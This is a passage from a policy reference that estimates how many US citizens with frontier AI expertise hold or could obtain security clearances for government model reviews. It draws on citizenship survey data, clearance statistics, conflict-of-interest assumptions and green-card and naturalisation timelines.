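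Staff then looked up each person in online CVs, LinkedIn profiles, Wikipedia and press coverage. They marked someone as foreign-born or foreign-educated if they found that the person was born, attended high school, or earned any university degree abroad. They did not count someone as foreign if the record was unclear, so 152 is a minimum. But the definition can also include people born in the United States. A woman from Ohio with a master's degree from Oxford would qualify as "foreign-educated", although she is as eligible for a clearance as any other American. CSET doesn't say how many of the 152 are like her, or make any claim about anyone's legal status.

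The age of the group matters more than either of these errors. Most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers were over 45, and CSET thinks most of them reached the United States before 2010. By the time of the study they had probably lived there for well over a decade. That is long enough for many immigrants to get a green card and then citizenship, so Tomás is a better model for this group than Luca.

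The list is also a poor guide to who can examine a frontier model. About 61% of the men and 72% of the women were late in their careers or had retired by 2022, and roughly three-quarters had worked mainly at universities while publishing. Counting papers favours people whose names go on everything a large laboratory produces. The most prolific author averaged 75 papers a year, and CSET notes doubts about how much anyone can contribute to so many. The citation list includes more people from industry, 61 of its hundred members, but it still rests on papers from before ChatGPT.

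Even so, the countries of origin are useful to a security officer. China accounted for 50 of the 152, India for 14, Britain for 10 and Taiwan for 9. About a third of the foreign group, and nearly a quarter of all 217, therefore have ties to China. Chinese relatives cause applicants more trouble under Guideline B than relatives from any other country, even after the applicant has naturalised.

### Conference authors

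The Global AI Talent Tracker covers a younger group. Its researchers, at the Paulson Institute's former in-house think tank, MacroPolo, sampled papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective machine-learning conferences, and looked up where every author had studied and worked. They used the country of an author's first degree as a stand-in for origin.

The first edition covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) returned to that dataset, which Sheehan had helped build, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Among the authors at American institutions in 2019, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India, so 69% were foreign by this measure.

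The 2022 conference sample covered 186 papers and 867 authors. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that people with American or Chinese first degrees made up 75% of authors at US institutions, up from 58% in 2019. Its text doesn't split the 75%, but a New York Times report, carried by WRAL TechWire as *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, puts the Chinese share at 38% and the American share at 37%. The share with foreign first degrees was therefore 63% in 2022. This was lower than in 2019, even though the Chinese share had grown, because the share from all other countries fell from 42% to 25%.

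People often confuse these figures with another pair from the same project. Of all the authors sampled worldwide in 2022, 47% had Chinese first degrees and 18% had American ones. The 47% includes people who have never left China. Anyone who applies the worldwide numbers to American laboratories will conclude that 82% of their researchers are foreign, when the tracker's own figure is 63%. Secondary accounts make this mistake easy. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025) labels its numbers correctly, but it gives the worldwide shares for 2022 and then, in the next paragraph, the shares at American institutions for 2019. It also says that China's worldwide share rose by 18 percent, when it rose by 18 percentage points, from 29% to 47%, which is an increase of about 62%.

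The rise in the American share between the two editions, from 31% to 37%, may not be real because it is within the margin of error. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of 7% for the sample as a whole and a larger one for any part of it.

A researcher's first degree is a weak clue to citizenship, which matters for staffing a review. The tracker would count a researcher with a first degree from Beijing as Chinese, even if she had been an American citizen for ten years. It would count someone who came from Seoul as a child as American if he went to college in the United States, and would do the same for a Canadian who studied at MIT as an undergraduate and never naturalised.

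The 2019 sample is even harder to use because it could include people working abroad and it included graduate students. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) explains that "US institutions" meant institutions with their headquarters in the United States, so someone in an American company's Beijing office could count. MacroPolo also calculated that if every international student left, the country would lose more than 60% of its top-tier AI students and nearly 20% of its top-tier researchers overall. About a fifth of the sample were therefore international students, and hardly any of them could have held a clearance. The same numbers imply that students of all nationalities made up nearly a third of the sample, and most cleared reviews would call for people with more experience than students have.

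NeurIPS authorship is also a weaker indicator than it once was of who builds frontier models. Developers treat their training methods as trade secrets, so many of the people with the most relevant experience probably publish little of their work.

### Staff at the AI companies

In June 2025, Meta named 11 researchers it had recruited for its new Superintelligence Lab, all of them immigrants. Fry and Glennon, citing The Economic Times, add that most came from India and China and that nearly all had doctorates from American universities.

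Meta recruited these 11 people individually in one summer from among the best-known researchers in the field, and the list leaves out everyone who already worked there. The 100% figure therefore doesn't show what share of a company's whole staff is foreign-born. The list also records where people came from rather than their current citizenship, and several of the 11 may be naturalised citizens.

The career records in the same paper are much better evidence, although they are older. Of the 1,757 people with AI doctorates, 52% had taken their first degree outside the United States. The share was higher among those whose first job was at a large technology company: 68% of the 127 at Google, 67% of the 66 at Facebook, 64% of the 55 at Microsoft, 75% of the 40 at Amazon and 78% of the 23 at Apple. It was 51% of the 45 who stayed in academia at Stanford and 43% of the 21 who went to Harvard. These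 groups are small, but the share was consistently higher at companies than at universities. IBM (48% of 21) was the exception among the larger employers.

Fry and Glennon link this difference to what happens during the doctorate. They divide the foreign students into those with first degrees from low- and middle-income Asian countries, nearly all of them from India or China, and everyone else. In the Asian group, 55% did an industry internship during the doctorate, compared with 27% of students with American first degrees. Afterwards, 51% of the Asian group took a first job at one of 22 leading employers, compared with 26% of those with American first degrees and 38% of other foreign students. Foreign students more often had supervisors who wrote papers with industry researchers, and in the Asian group those ties were associated with a larger increase in internships. These are all correlations,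 as Fry and Glennon note. Still, an organiser who staffs a cleared review from universities will find more people with American first degrees and fewer who have worked inside a large AI company.

The share of the AI graduates with American first degrees also varied by university. It was 64% at Stanford, 58% at MIT and Berkeley, 31% at the University of Illinois, and 19% at the University of Southern California.

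Fry and Glennon also tested the first-degree measure, which few others who use it have done. They emailed a survey to the graduates, and about 220 of the 1,577 they could reach (14%) completed it. Among them, the measure had correctly identified 81% of the immigrants and 98% of the natives. These rates allow a rough correction. If the true immigrant share is p, the share with a foreign first degree should be 0.81p + 0.02(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.52 gives a p of about 0.63, so the true immigrant share of these graduates was probably nearer 63% than 52%, provided the people who replied were typical. The same calculation for Google's recruits gives 84%.

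The correction has less effect on the number barred from clearances. The immigrants the measure misses mostly came as children, like Daniel, or for college. They have had longer to naturalise than someone who arrived for a doctorate at 24.

These records end with the class of 2018, and CSET collected the career data in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Neither these records nor the Meta list breaks down any company's staff by citizenship. A developer could work out its own breakdown, because American employers must have each new employee state on Form I-9 whether they are a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. Anyone organising a review should ask the developer for this breakdown, by team if possible, before relying on outside estimates.

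### From foreign-born to non-citizen

Another federal survey, the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, makes the conversion possible. It follows people who earned doctorates in science, engineering and health at American universities and asks about their citizenship. In 2023, 36,350 people with doctorates in computer and information sciences were living and working in the United States, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*. Of these, 13,200 were native-born citizens, 11,500 were naturalised citizens and 11,700 were non-citizens. The center rounds to the nearest 50, so the three groups add up to slightly more than the total. Among the non-citizens, 8,350 were permanent residents and 3,350 were on temporary visas.

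The arithmetic is short:

- Foreign-born: 11,500 + 11,700 = 23,200, and 23,200 ÷ 36,350 = 64%.
- Non-citizen: 11,700 ÷ 36,350 = 32%.
- Non-citizens as a share of the foreign-born: 11,700 ÷ 23,200 = 50%.

So treating "foreign-born" as "barred from a clearance" doubles the true share in this workforce, from 32% to 64%. Sampling error could move the 32% by two or three points either way. Neighbouring fields look similar. In electrical and computer engineering, 71% were foreign-born and 29% were non-citizens, and in statistics, 66% and 27%. The 64% is also close to the corrected 63% for the graduates Fry and Glennon studied, which is reassuring because the two estimates come from different data and methods.

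The survey leaves out people with foreign doctorates and people without doctorates, and frontier developers employ many of both. Researchers who trained abroad and moved for a job have usually had less time to naturalise, so the non-citizen share among them is probably above 32%. The share among engineers without doctorates could be higher or lower.

A single rate of 50% is also too crude, because naturalisation depends heavily on time. The next table comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by selected demographic characteristics*, which covers all fields of science, engineering and health together.

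| Years since doctorate | Naturalised citizens | Non-citizens | Non-citizens as share of foreign-born |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 11,400 | 50,350 | 82% |
| 6 to 10 | 25,800 | 44,350 | 63% |
| 11 to 15 | 39,300 | 19,550 | 33% |
| 16 to 20 | 40,850 | 9,200 | 18% |
| 21 to 25 | 32,550 | 5,150 | 14% |
| More than 25 | 62,350 | 5,400 | 8% |

The table compares different people at different stages in 2023, so it does not show what will happen to today's graduates. Some of those who never naturalised are missing from the older rows because they have left the country. Many of the older immigrants also had shorter waits for green cards than Indian applicants face now. People with computing doctorates may also naturalise more slowly than those in the average field. Across all fields and ages, 39% of foreign-born doctorate holders were non-citizens, compared with 50% in computing, though part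 of that difference may be that people with computing doctorates are younger.

With those cautions, the rates can turn the popular figures into estimates of how many researchers are barred. For CSET's senior authors, the low rate is 17%, the non-citizen share of foreign-born doctorate holders aged 45 and over, and the high rate is 50%, the average for computing. For the NeurIPS authors, the range runs from that 50% average to the rate for people within five years of a doctorate. Google's recruits from the classes of 2014 to 2018 are now eight to twelve years past graduation, so the two middle rates, 63% and 33%, apply to them.

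| Group | Published figure | Non-citizen rate applied | Estimated non-citizens in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing doctorates, 2024 | 58% on temporary visas | None needed | At least 58% |
| Computing doctorate holders working in the US, 2023 | 64% foreign-born | Measured directly | 32% |
| CSET's leading authors | 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated | 17% to 50% | 12% to 35% |
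| NeurIPS 2022 authors at US institutions | 63% with a foreign first degree | 50% to 82% | 32% to 52% |
| Google's first-job recruits, classes of 2014–18 | 68% with a foreign first degree | 33% to 63% | 22% to 43% |

The barred share of the CSET group is probably close to the bottom of its range, given its members' ages, and the 70% figure may overstate it almost sixfold. The barred share of the NeurIPS sample is more likely to be near the top of its range, because the sample includes graduate students, who have had almost no time to naturalise, and because people with a foreign first degree have spent less of their lives in the United States than some other immigrants.

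An organiser looking for senior scientists to chair a panel can therefore largely ignore the headline figures on citizenship. The headline figure is nearly right, however, for an organiser who needs a reviewer three years out of a doctorate who has recently trained a large model, because more than four-fifths of the foreign-born in that age group are still non-citizens.

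## Estimating how many experts are cleared or could be

Nobody appears to have published a count of people with both frontier AI expertise and a security clearance. A rough calculation suggests that about 14 of them would be independent of the developers and free to join a review. That estimate falls below one person under pessimistic assumptions and rises to about 120 under optimistic ones. If the government had already cleared every suitable citizen, the central estimate would be about 220. Most of the inputs are guesses, so these figures give only an order of magnitude.

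The government doesn't seem to have a count either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) examines how quickly agencies could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. Interviews for the report indicated that no comprehensive database of cleared AI security professionals exists, and that agencies often don't know what technical skills other agencies have. Companies are reluctant to describe their in-house expertise, partly because doing so can reveal their commercial plans.

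### Official clearance totals

The last government-wide clearance totals are as of 1 October 2019. They come from the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence compiled for Congress. The office has released no later edition, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a July 2026 post for the job board ClearedJobs.Net.

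| Group, 1 October 2019 | Confidential or Secret | Top Secret | Total eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government employees and military | 2,185,768 | 711,404 | 2,897,172 |
| Contractors and consultants | 533,009 | 497,271 | 1,030,280 |
| Other, mostly people whose type of employment is not on record | 141,100 | 175,385 | 316,485 |
| All | 2,859,877 | 1,384,060 | 4,243,937 |

Only 2,949,756 of these people were "in access", meaning they had had the briefing that lets someone start reading classified material. The other 1.3 million had passed an investigation but had no current access. Many were in military posts that might need it at short notice.

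Newer figures cover different groups and don't agree. Jones cites an official estimate of about 5.4 million people in the "national security population" in October 2022. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reports that in January 2025 an official put the number of clearance holders under continuous vetting, the automated checks that have replaced periodic reinvestigations, at roughly four million. The trade site ClearanceJobs puts the Defense Department's eligible population at about 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, up from 4.6 million in fiscal 2021. Between 2.2 and 2.4 million of the 5.5 million were in access.

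The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the interagency body that oversees vetting reform, attributes the recent growth to hiring in the armed forces and federal law enforcement, so the rise since 2021 has little to do with AI. The council's series also counts people who have left their jobs but remain eligible. It excludes staff at the NSA and three other defence intelligence agencies, including the agency that runs the classified AI benchmark.

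Changes in record-keeping can also shift the totals. In 2014 the number of cleared people fell by more than 635,000, or 12.3%, but most of those removed had no access to classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). The same year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that five parts of the Defense Department listed more eligible employees than they had in total. Officials told GAO that the database did not always remove people who left.

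The data have not become much more reliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had reported for one quarter of 2024, including numbers of clearance holders, and found that 191 were inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the inaccurate ones were off by at least half. GAO did not choose the agencies at random, so the error rate may be different in the rest of the government.

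Even perfect totals wouldn't show how many clearance holders are AI experts, because they don't include anyone's skills. There would be more than 4,000 cleared experts if one clearance holder in a thousand had frontier expertise, but only about 42 if the rate were one in a hundred thousand. The totals do provide a rough base rate. The United States had roughly 230 million adult citizens in 2019, so slightly under 2% were eligible for a clearance at any level and about 0.6% for Top Secret.

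### AI specialists in and near government

Counting team by team does not give a much better estimate. CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department, had just over 20 staff in late 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and some of them may not hold clearances. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, but some have since left. The NSA keeps the size of its AI staff confidential.

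The Defense Department has had trouble identifying its own AI specialists. The Institute cites a 2023 GAO study that found significant problems in how the department tracks its AI workforce. It also cites a 2021 CSET study, which concluded that there was AI talent among soldiers and civilian staff but that it was hard to find because different parts of the department organise and label their workers differently.

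One person interviewed for the Institute's study said that the national laboratories have more AI expertise than people generally know about and are less short of staff than other agencies, though they too struggle to recruit. The laboratories also have a very large supercomputer and access to some of OpenAI's models through a partnership with the company. But using a company's model for weapons research does not give someone frontier expertise as this reference defines it, which requires having trained such a model or tested its safeguards.

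Federally funded research centres such as MITRE, RAND and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory also employ AI specialists, and a much larger share of their staff hold clearances than at ordinary private firms. The Institute considers them the government's most accessible source of outside help, but judges that they could not supply enough people on their own and that frontier AI companies employ more researchers with practical experience of the newest systems.

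### The calculation

Without a count, the best available method is to start with everyone who has the right expertise and remove the people who could not serve:

*reviewers = experts × citizen share × cleared share × conflict-free share × available share*

Each share applies only to the people who remain after the previous step. For example, the 40% in the conflict-free row below means 40% of cleared citizens with frontier expertise. All the inputs in this first version are assumptions.

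| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the United States | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who are citizens | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Share of those who are cleared | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those free of a conflict of interest | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those willing and available | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Cleared reviewers left | 0.6 | 11 | 96 |

In the central case, 2,250 of the 5,000 experts are citizens. About 112 of those citizens are cleared, and 45 of the cleared citizens have no conflict of interest. Of those 45, 11 can take part, which is just enough for one panel of ten.

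The same calculation can estimate how many experts are clearable, like Grace, the professor who could pass an investigation but has never had a sponsor. If 80% of citizens with frontier expertise would pass, replacing the 5% with 80% leaves 1,800 people after the clearance step, 720 after the conflict step and 180 at the end.

### Checking the inputs

#### Citizens

Earlier estimates in this reference suggest that citizens make up 68% of people with American computing doctorates and between 48% and 68% of NeurIPS authors, probably near the bottom of that range. A central value of 55% therefore seems more reasonable than 45%, with 48% and 68% as the low and high values.

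This change raises the central estimate of cleared reviewers from 11 to 14, and of clearable reviewers from 180 to 220. With the other low and high inputs unchanged, the range for cleared reviewers is 0.9 to 119. The rest of this section uses the revised figures.

#### People who would pass

Defense Department figures make 80% look far too low, but they don't measure the failure rate for new applicants. The department's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2%, according to Jones. Those cases included people who already held clearances and people who needed only a building pass or a check on their suitability for a job.

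Some agencies have denied many more applicants. Government Executive's *Federal Agencies Continue to Shed Security Clearance Holders* (2016) reports that in 2015 the CIA denied 8.5% of initial applicants, while the State Department approved 99.9%. Part of the gap comes from how denials are counted. Jones notes that the State Department and the FBI may drop an unsuitable applicant before the clearance decision, which doesn't count as a denial.

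None of these rates describes foreign-born AI researchers. In Jones's breakdown of 486 refusals of contractor staff in 2017, officials cited money problems in 378 cases, foreign influence in 33 and foreign preference in 23. Most people who apply for clearances were probably born in the United States, so the low counts for foreign influence and foreign preference don't show that foreign ties rarely matter.

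According to the doctorate survey, about 53% of the citizens with computing doctorates who were working in the country in 2023 were born citizens, and 47% had naturalised. If the born citizens pass at 91.5%, which matches the CIA's refusal rate, about two-thirds of the naturalised citizens would have to pass for the overall rate to be 80%. That is believable because Guideline B counts heavily against applicants with close relatives in China, so 80% can stay as an assumption.

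#### People already cleared

The 5% figure would mean that citizens with frontier expertise hold clearances at nearly three times the rate of all adult citizens. Some have worked at national laboratories, in the armed forces or for defence contractors, which might justify the higher rate. But many went straight from a doctorate to a technology company and never had a job that required a clearance. The low value of 2% is close to the rate for all adult citizens.

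#### Conflicts of interest

The 40% is also an assumption, and people will disagree about what should count as a conflict. An employee of the developer under review clearly has one, as does a former employee who still owns its shares. An employee of a rival developer is a harder case. She has no reason to review the model leniently, but her employer would profit from the model's failure and from learning its secrets.

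Conflict-of-interest law is more flexible than this. Federal employees face strict limits on working on matters that affect their own finances, and the Institute for Law & AI expects these rules to exclude many company researchers, whose pay often includes shares or share options. Agencies can reduce the problem by appointing an expert as a special government employee, who serves only part of the year under looser rules, or as a contractor, to whom the rules apply differently. Either might make an appointment lawful, but it would not make a reviewer with a million dollars of a developer's stock more independent.

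#### Willingness and availability

The government's lower pay will deter some company researchers. In 2025, an agency could pay an appointed expert or consultant at most about $163,000 a year, while leading researchers at frontier companies can earn seven- or eight-figure packages. An expert can waive the government salary and stay on her employer's payroll, but then she has the conflict described above.

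The Institute also expects companies to resist lending staff during a crisis, when they need them themselves. Rules on past drug use could discourage or disqualify other candidates, particularly around San Francisco. University researchers are easier to borrow during the summer, and a federal programme lets agencies share the cost of a temporary assignment with a university or non-profit. The programme excludes for-profit companies, so a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic could not use it.

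A figure of 25% therefore looks too high for company staff and perhaps too low for academics. It would be far too high for a review that needed people full-time within days.

### Who counts as an expert

The number of experts depends on how much hands-on experience a review requires. The next table applies the same shares (55% citizens, 40% free of conflicts, 25% available) to assumed headcounts for three definitions of an expert.

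| Definition of expert | Assumed number in the US | Cleared reviewers (5% cleared) | Clearable reviewers (80% would pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at top machine-learning conferences | 10,000 | 28 | 440 |
| Research staff at leading AI laboratories | 5,000 | 14 | 220 |
| People who have run dangerous-capability or alignment evaluations | 500 | 1 | 22 |

The conference definition is the loosest. It includes graduate students and people who work on topics like image compression, who could check a developer's statistics but might not know how to bring out a model's hidden hacking skills. An organiser could refine the 10,000 estimate by counting the names on recent accepted papers and removing authors who live abroad.

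Staff at leading laboratories know more about current models, but the table overstates how many could serve as reviewers because it assumes the same proportion of all three groups is free of conflicts of interest. These staff all work for a developer, and many own stock in it. If only 10% had no relevant conflict, 3 cleared reviewers and 55 who could be cleared would remain.

The last definition is closest to what the organiser of a dangerous-capabilities review needs. The Institute says that frontier companies employ "hundreds of researchers" on alignment, safety and security, which supports a figure in the hundreds but not 500 specifically. Some of those researchers have never run an evaluation, but the count should also include evaluators at CAISI and at non-profit groups such as METR, which tests models for developers. These groups are small, but the Institute thinks their staff may be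 more likely to be citizens than staff at large technology companies, because organisations with little money are less able to sponsor visas.

Using one of the much larger headcounts available would badly distort the result. An opinion article in The Hill points out that "AI workforce" has no standard definition. An older estimate, reported by Hu in the South China Morning Post, put the number of AI "researchers and practitioners" worldwide at about 300,000. Suppose an organiser counted everyone in the United States with "AI" in their job title and got 50,000. The same shares would give 138 cleared reviewers, but most of them might have built customer-service chatbots or managed data.

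Broad counts can also hide a shortage in the specialised jobs from which a cleared review needs people. CSET's *AI hiring is hard but that doesn't mean there's a skills gap*, written during the Biden administration, reported little evidence of a large, general lack of AI workers. It described any shortage as probably limited to a few highly specialised jobs, such as research scientist.

### Which inputs matter most

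Two inputs account for most of the range. In the table below, one input at a time moves from its low to its high value while the others stay at their central values.

| Input changed | Low to high | Cleared reviewers left |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 2,000 to 10,000 | 6 to 28 |
| Share who are citizens | 48% to 68% | 12 to 17 |
| Share cleared | 2% to 10% | 6 to 28 |
| Share free of a conflict | 30% to 50% | 10 to 17 |
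| Share willing and available | 15% to 35% | 8 to 19 |

Varying either the number of experts or the share cleared changes the estimate fivefold. When all five inputs vary together, the high estimate is about 138 times the low one. The number of experts and the share cleared together account for a factor of 25, and the other three inputs for a factor of about 5.5.

Citizenship has the smallest effect on the range because it is the best-measured input, but it still removes 45% of experts in the central case. If every expert became a citizen, the number of cleared reviewers would stay at 14 until the government investigated the new citizens. It would then rise only to 25, assuming that they came to hold clearances at the same rate as existing citizens.

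An organiser with time for only one study should therefore find out who already holds a clearance. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that each federal agency list its staff's clearances alongside their technical skills, including combinations such as AI and biosecurity. These lists would replace the guess about cleared experts inside government with a count. Developers, universities and research centres could do the same for their staff, although a public list would also help foreign intelligence services.

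### When the shares depend on each other

The shares are correlated, so simply multiplying them is inaccurate. Cleared experts are more likely than others to be free of conflicts and available, because they tend to work for government, national laboratories, research centres and defence contractors. Few of them own stock in a frontier developer, and their employers are used to lending staff to agencies.

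For example, suppose 120 of the 138 cleared experts implied by the central inputs work in or near government, where 80% have no conflict and 40% of those are available. That gives 38 reviewers. The other 18 experts work at companies and universities, where the original shares of 40% and 25% leave 2 reviewers. The total is 40, almost three times the original estimate.

The same clustering can also lower the estimate. If cleared people are concentrated in organisations that do not train frontier models, fewer frontier experts are likely to be cleared. At the low value of 2%, only 55 experts would be cleared. If 48 of them worked in or near government, the same arithmetic would leave 16 reviewers, close to the original 14. The two errors roughly cancel here only because of the numbers chosen.

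A developer's own cleared employees could not serve as independent reviewers of its models. Large technology companies with government contracts need some cleared staff, and frontier developers may have them too. Such an employee could help the panel by reading the NSA's assessment of her company's model and explaining why the model had behaved in a certain way, but she would be speaking for the company. Counting her would overstate the supply of reviewers for that model, although she might be eligible to review a competitor's.

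In the 2019 totals, 33% of all eligible people and 48% of eligible contractors had Top Secret eligibility. If cleared AI experts followed the same pattern, a Top Secret review could draw on between 4 and 7 of the 14. The proportion may be higher among experts at the national laboratories, but some of the evidence could be in a compartment that only a few of them can access.

Reviewers also need to understand particular dangers. The people the Institute interviewed said that experts with outstanding skill in both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity, are exceedingly rare. Splitting 14 reviewers equally among the four areas Amodei wants outsiders to test would put three or four in each. It is more likely that most would be in cybersecurity, where the government already employs many cleared specialists.

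### The time it takes to clear someone

The gap between 14 cleared reviewers and 220 who could be cleared is larger than the effect of any single input on the estimate. It can close only if investigations finish before the review begins. In 2026, an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days from start to finish and a Secret clearance took 197, according to ClearanceJobs. Deciding the case after the investigation ended took 126 days, more than half of the Top Secret total.

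Official figures for the whole executive branch are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects averages, for the quarter ending in June, of 146 days for the tier that includes Top Secret and 82 days for the tier that includes Secret. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many applicants with relatives abroad, so the longer times are a safer assumption for a naturalised researcher.

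Either wait is far longer than the 30 days the government may have with a model. But when someone who is already cleared changes jobs within the Defense Department, the department takes only about two days to accept the earlier vetting.

Former clearance holders are an overlooked group between these extremes. More than three million people in the Defense Department's records are eligible for access to classified information but don't currently have it. Some may be former military cyber specialists or intelligence analysts who now work on AI. ClearanceJobs argues that employers' difficulty in hiring cleared people is often a matching problem, and favours a "Clearance Ready Reserve" that would keep track of cleared people after they leave. They need to be found fairly soon, because the government's new vetting rules require anyone who has been away for more than five years to repeat initial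 vetting.

The Institute proposes a broader national AI reserve corps, in which the government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and research groups in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods as special government employees. This could turn many of the 220 into cleared reviewers. Contractors could not build such a reserve because they may not keep a cache of cleared employees, so an agency would have to appoint the members and justify their need for access. The agency would also have to recruit widely enough to have independent reviewers for every developer, since a reservist from OpenAI could not independently review its next model.

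## Telling whether the pool is shrinking

The number of clearable experts is probably still growing, but more slowly than before 2026, because the government now approves far fewer citizenship applications. Their share of the field is probably falling. The pool is almost certainly shrinking relative to the demand for cleared reviewers, because much of that demand first appeared in 2026. Figures about visas and foreign students are poor evidence about the supply of reviewers today, because most of the people they count could not hold a clearance before the 2030s. Claims that America is losing its AI talent usually rest on these figures.

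### Inflows and outflows

The central assumptions used so far give 5,000 experts in the United States, of whom 2,750 are citizens and about 2,200 are clearable. (The 220 possible reviewers are the members of that group who have no conflict of interest and are free to serve.) The number of clearable experts a year from now will be:

*this year's number + citizens entering the field + naturalisations − departures abroad − retirements − people whose skills have gone out of date*

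Two other changes affect who can sit on a panel without changing this total. Some experts gain clearances while others' lapse, and an expert who takes a job at a frontier developer is no longer independent but remains eligible for a clearance.

When a non-citizen leaves, the current number of clearable experts doesn't change. If Luca, who is on a temporary visa, goes home tomorrow, the country loses someone who might have become clearable in about 2034.

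Some of these flows are almost impossible to track. Nobody outside government can say how many AI experts gained or lost a clearance last year. Naturalisation is the easiest to follow because US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) publishes quarterly figures, though they cover all immigrants, not just researchers.

### From a student visa to a clearance

Suppose Luca is Italian and arrived on a student visa in August 2018, aged 22. After a six-year doctorate, he joined a developer, at first on the work permission that comes with a student visa and later on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled professionals. In August 2025 his employer started his green-card application, and that date fixed his place in the queue.

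The length of the queue depends on where the applicant was born. The law provides at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and generally limits each country to 7% of the combined family and employment total, according to Business Today's *EB 2 vs EB 3* (2026). The limit normally applies by country of birth, so a Canadian citizen born in Hyderabad waits in the queue for India. Each month the State Department publishes cut-off dates, and an applicant whose place in the queue is dated before the cut-off can receive a green card. NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026) lists the November dates. Only one employment date, in a category for investors, changed in the December bulletin, according to Business Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026).

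Most people with advanced degrees apply in the second category, EB-2. The cut-off for Italians is 1 April 2025, so on 1 December 2026 the people at the front had waited 20 months. If Luca waits as long, he would get his green card in April 2027 and could apply for citizenship five years later. The average application now takes about 13 months, so he would become a citizen in May 2033. If a Top Secret clearance then takes the current 243 days, he would be cleared in January 2034, more than fifteen years after he landed.

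In the next table, only Luca's birthplace changes. EB-1 is the category for "priority workers", which in research means people with an outstanding record.

| Born in | Category | Cut-off date | Wait at the front of the queue | Year he could hold a Top Secret clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries | EB-1 | None | Processing only | 2032 or 2033 |
| Most countries | EB-2 | 1 April 2025 | 1 year 8 months | 2034 |
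| Mainland China | EB-1 | 1 August 2023 | 3 years 4 months | 2035 |
| Mainland China | EB-2 | 1 October 2021 | 5 years 2 months | 2037 |
| India | EB-1 | 1 February 2023 | 3 years 10 months | 2036 |
| India | EB-2 | 1 November 2013 | 13 years 1 month | 2045 |

In the table, all six versions of Luca find a sponsor for the clearance as soon as they take the oath, which is optimistic. Marriage to an American would shorten most of the waits. The table also leaves out the delay between approval and the oath ceremony and the option to apply up to 90 days before the five years are up, but these roughly cancel out.

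For an Indian in EB-2, even 2045 may be optimistic, because the people now at the front of the line have waited thirteen years and the line behind them may move more slowly. India's EB-2 cut-off date also went back ten months in June 2026, and UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) lists the category as closed to Indians in July. The bulletin shows no EB-2 queue for most other countries. The State Department attributes the recent forward movement in cut-off dates partly to a fall in the number of visas it issues, and warns that the dates could go back again.

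EB-1 saves an Indian researcher about nine years, and the best-known scientists will usually qualify for it. A young engineer at a developer may find it harder to qualify, because she needs to document an outstanding record and her employer may keep her best work secret.

By 2034 Luca's present knowledge will be worthless for testing a new model, so he will be useful only if he has kept working on the latest ones. He could do that most easily at a frontier developer, but working there would give him a conflict of interest. An organiser who needs reviewers soon should therefore recruit citizens without clearances, such as Grace, the university professor, whom an agency can clear in eight months.

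### The fall in naturalisations

USCIS approved 57,697 citizenship applications between April and June 2026, compared with 241,326 in the same months of 2025 and 218,720 in 2024, according to Newsweek's *Green card holders' citizenship approvals collapse before midterms* (2026). That is a 76% fall in a year. For the first eight months of 2026, the fall was 72%, according to a Washington Post analysis reported in Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026).

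Most of the people who would otherwise have become citizens are still waiting for a decision. UA.News' *US citizenship application approvals fall by 72%* (2026) reports that denials also fell, by 41% over the eight months. The agency is therefore deciding fewer cases overall, and the backlog has passed 800,000. But denials made up more than 20% of completed cases in July, up from 10% a year earlier.

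The Department of Homeland Security defends the change as the end of "rubber-stamping". It has brought back a harder civics test, raised the standard of English and begun to screen applicants' social media. Gazeta News' *Aprovações de cidadania americana caem 73% no primeiro ano do segundo mandato* (2026) adds that USCIS has cut its staff, and that nearly all applicants for employment-based green cards now need an interview, up from only about a fifth. Stricter vetting probably makes it only slightly easier for new citizens to get a clearance, because clearance investigators do their own work whatever USCIS has done.

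The effect on the pool can be roughly estimated. Among foreign-born people with American science doctorates, 82% were non-citizens within five years of graduation and 33% at eleven to fifteen years. That is consistent with about 8% of the remaining non-citizens naturalising each year, or somewhat fewer if many non-citizens left the country. At 8%, a group of 2,250 non-citizen experts would produce 180 new citizens a year. If two-thirds of them would pass an investigation, the pool gains 120 clearable experts a year. A 72% cut would reduce that gain to 34, a difference of 86 people, or about 4% of the 2,200.

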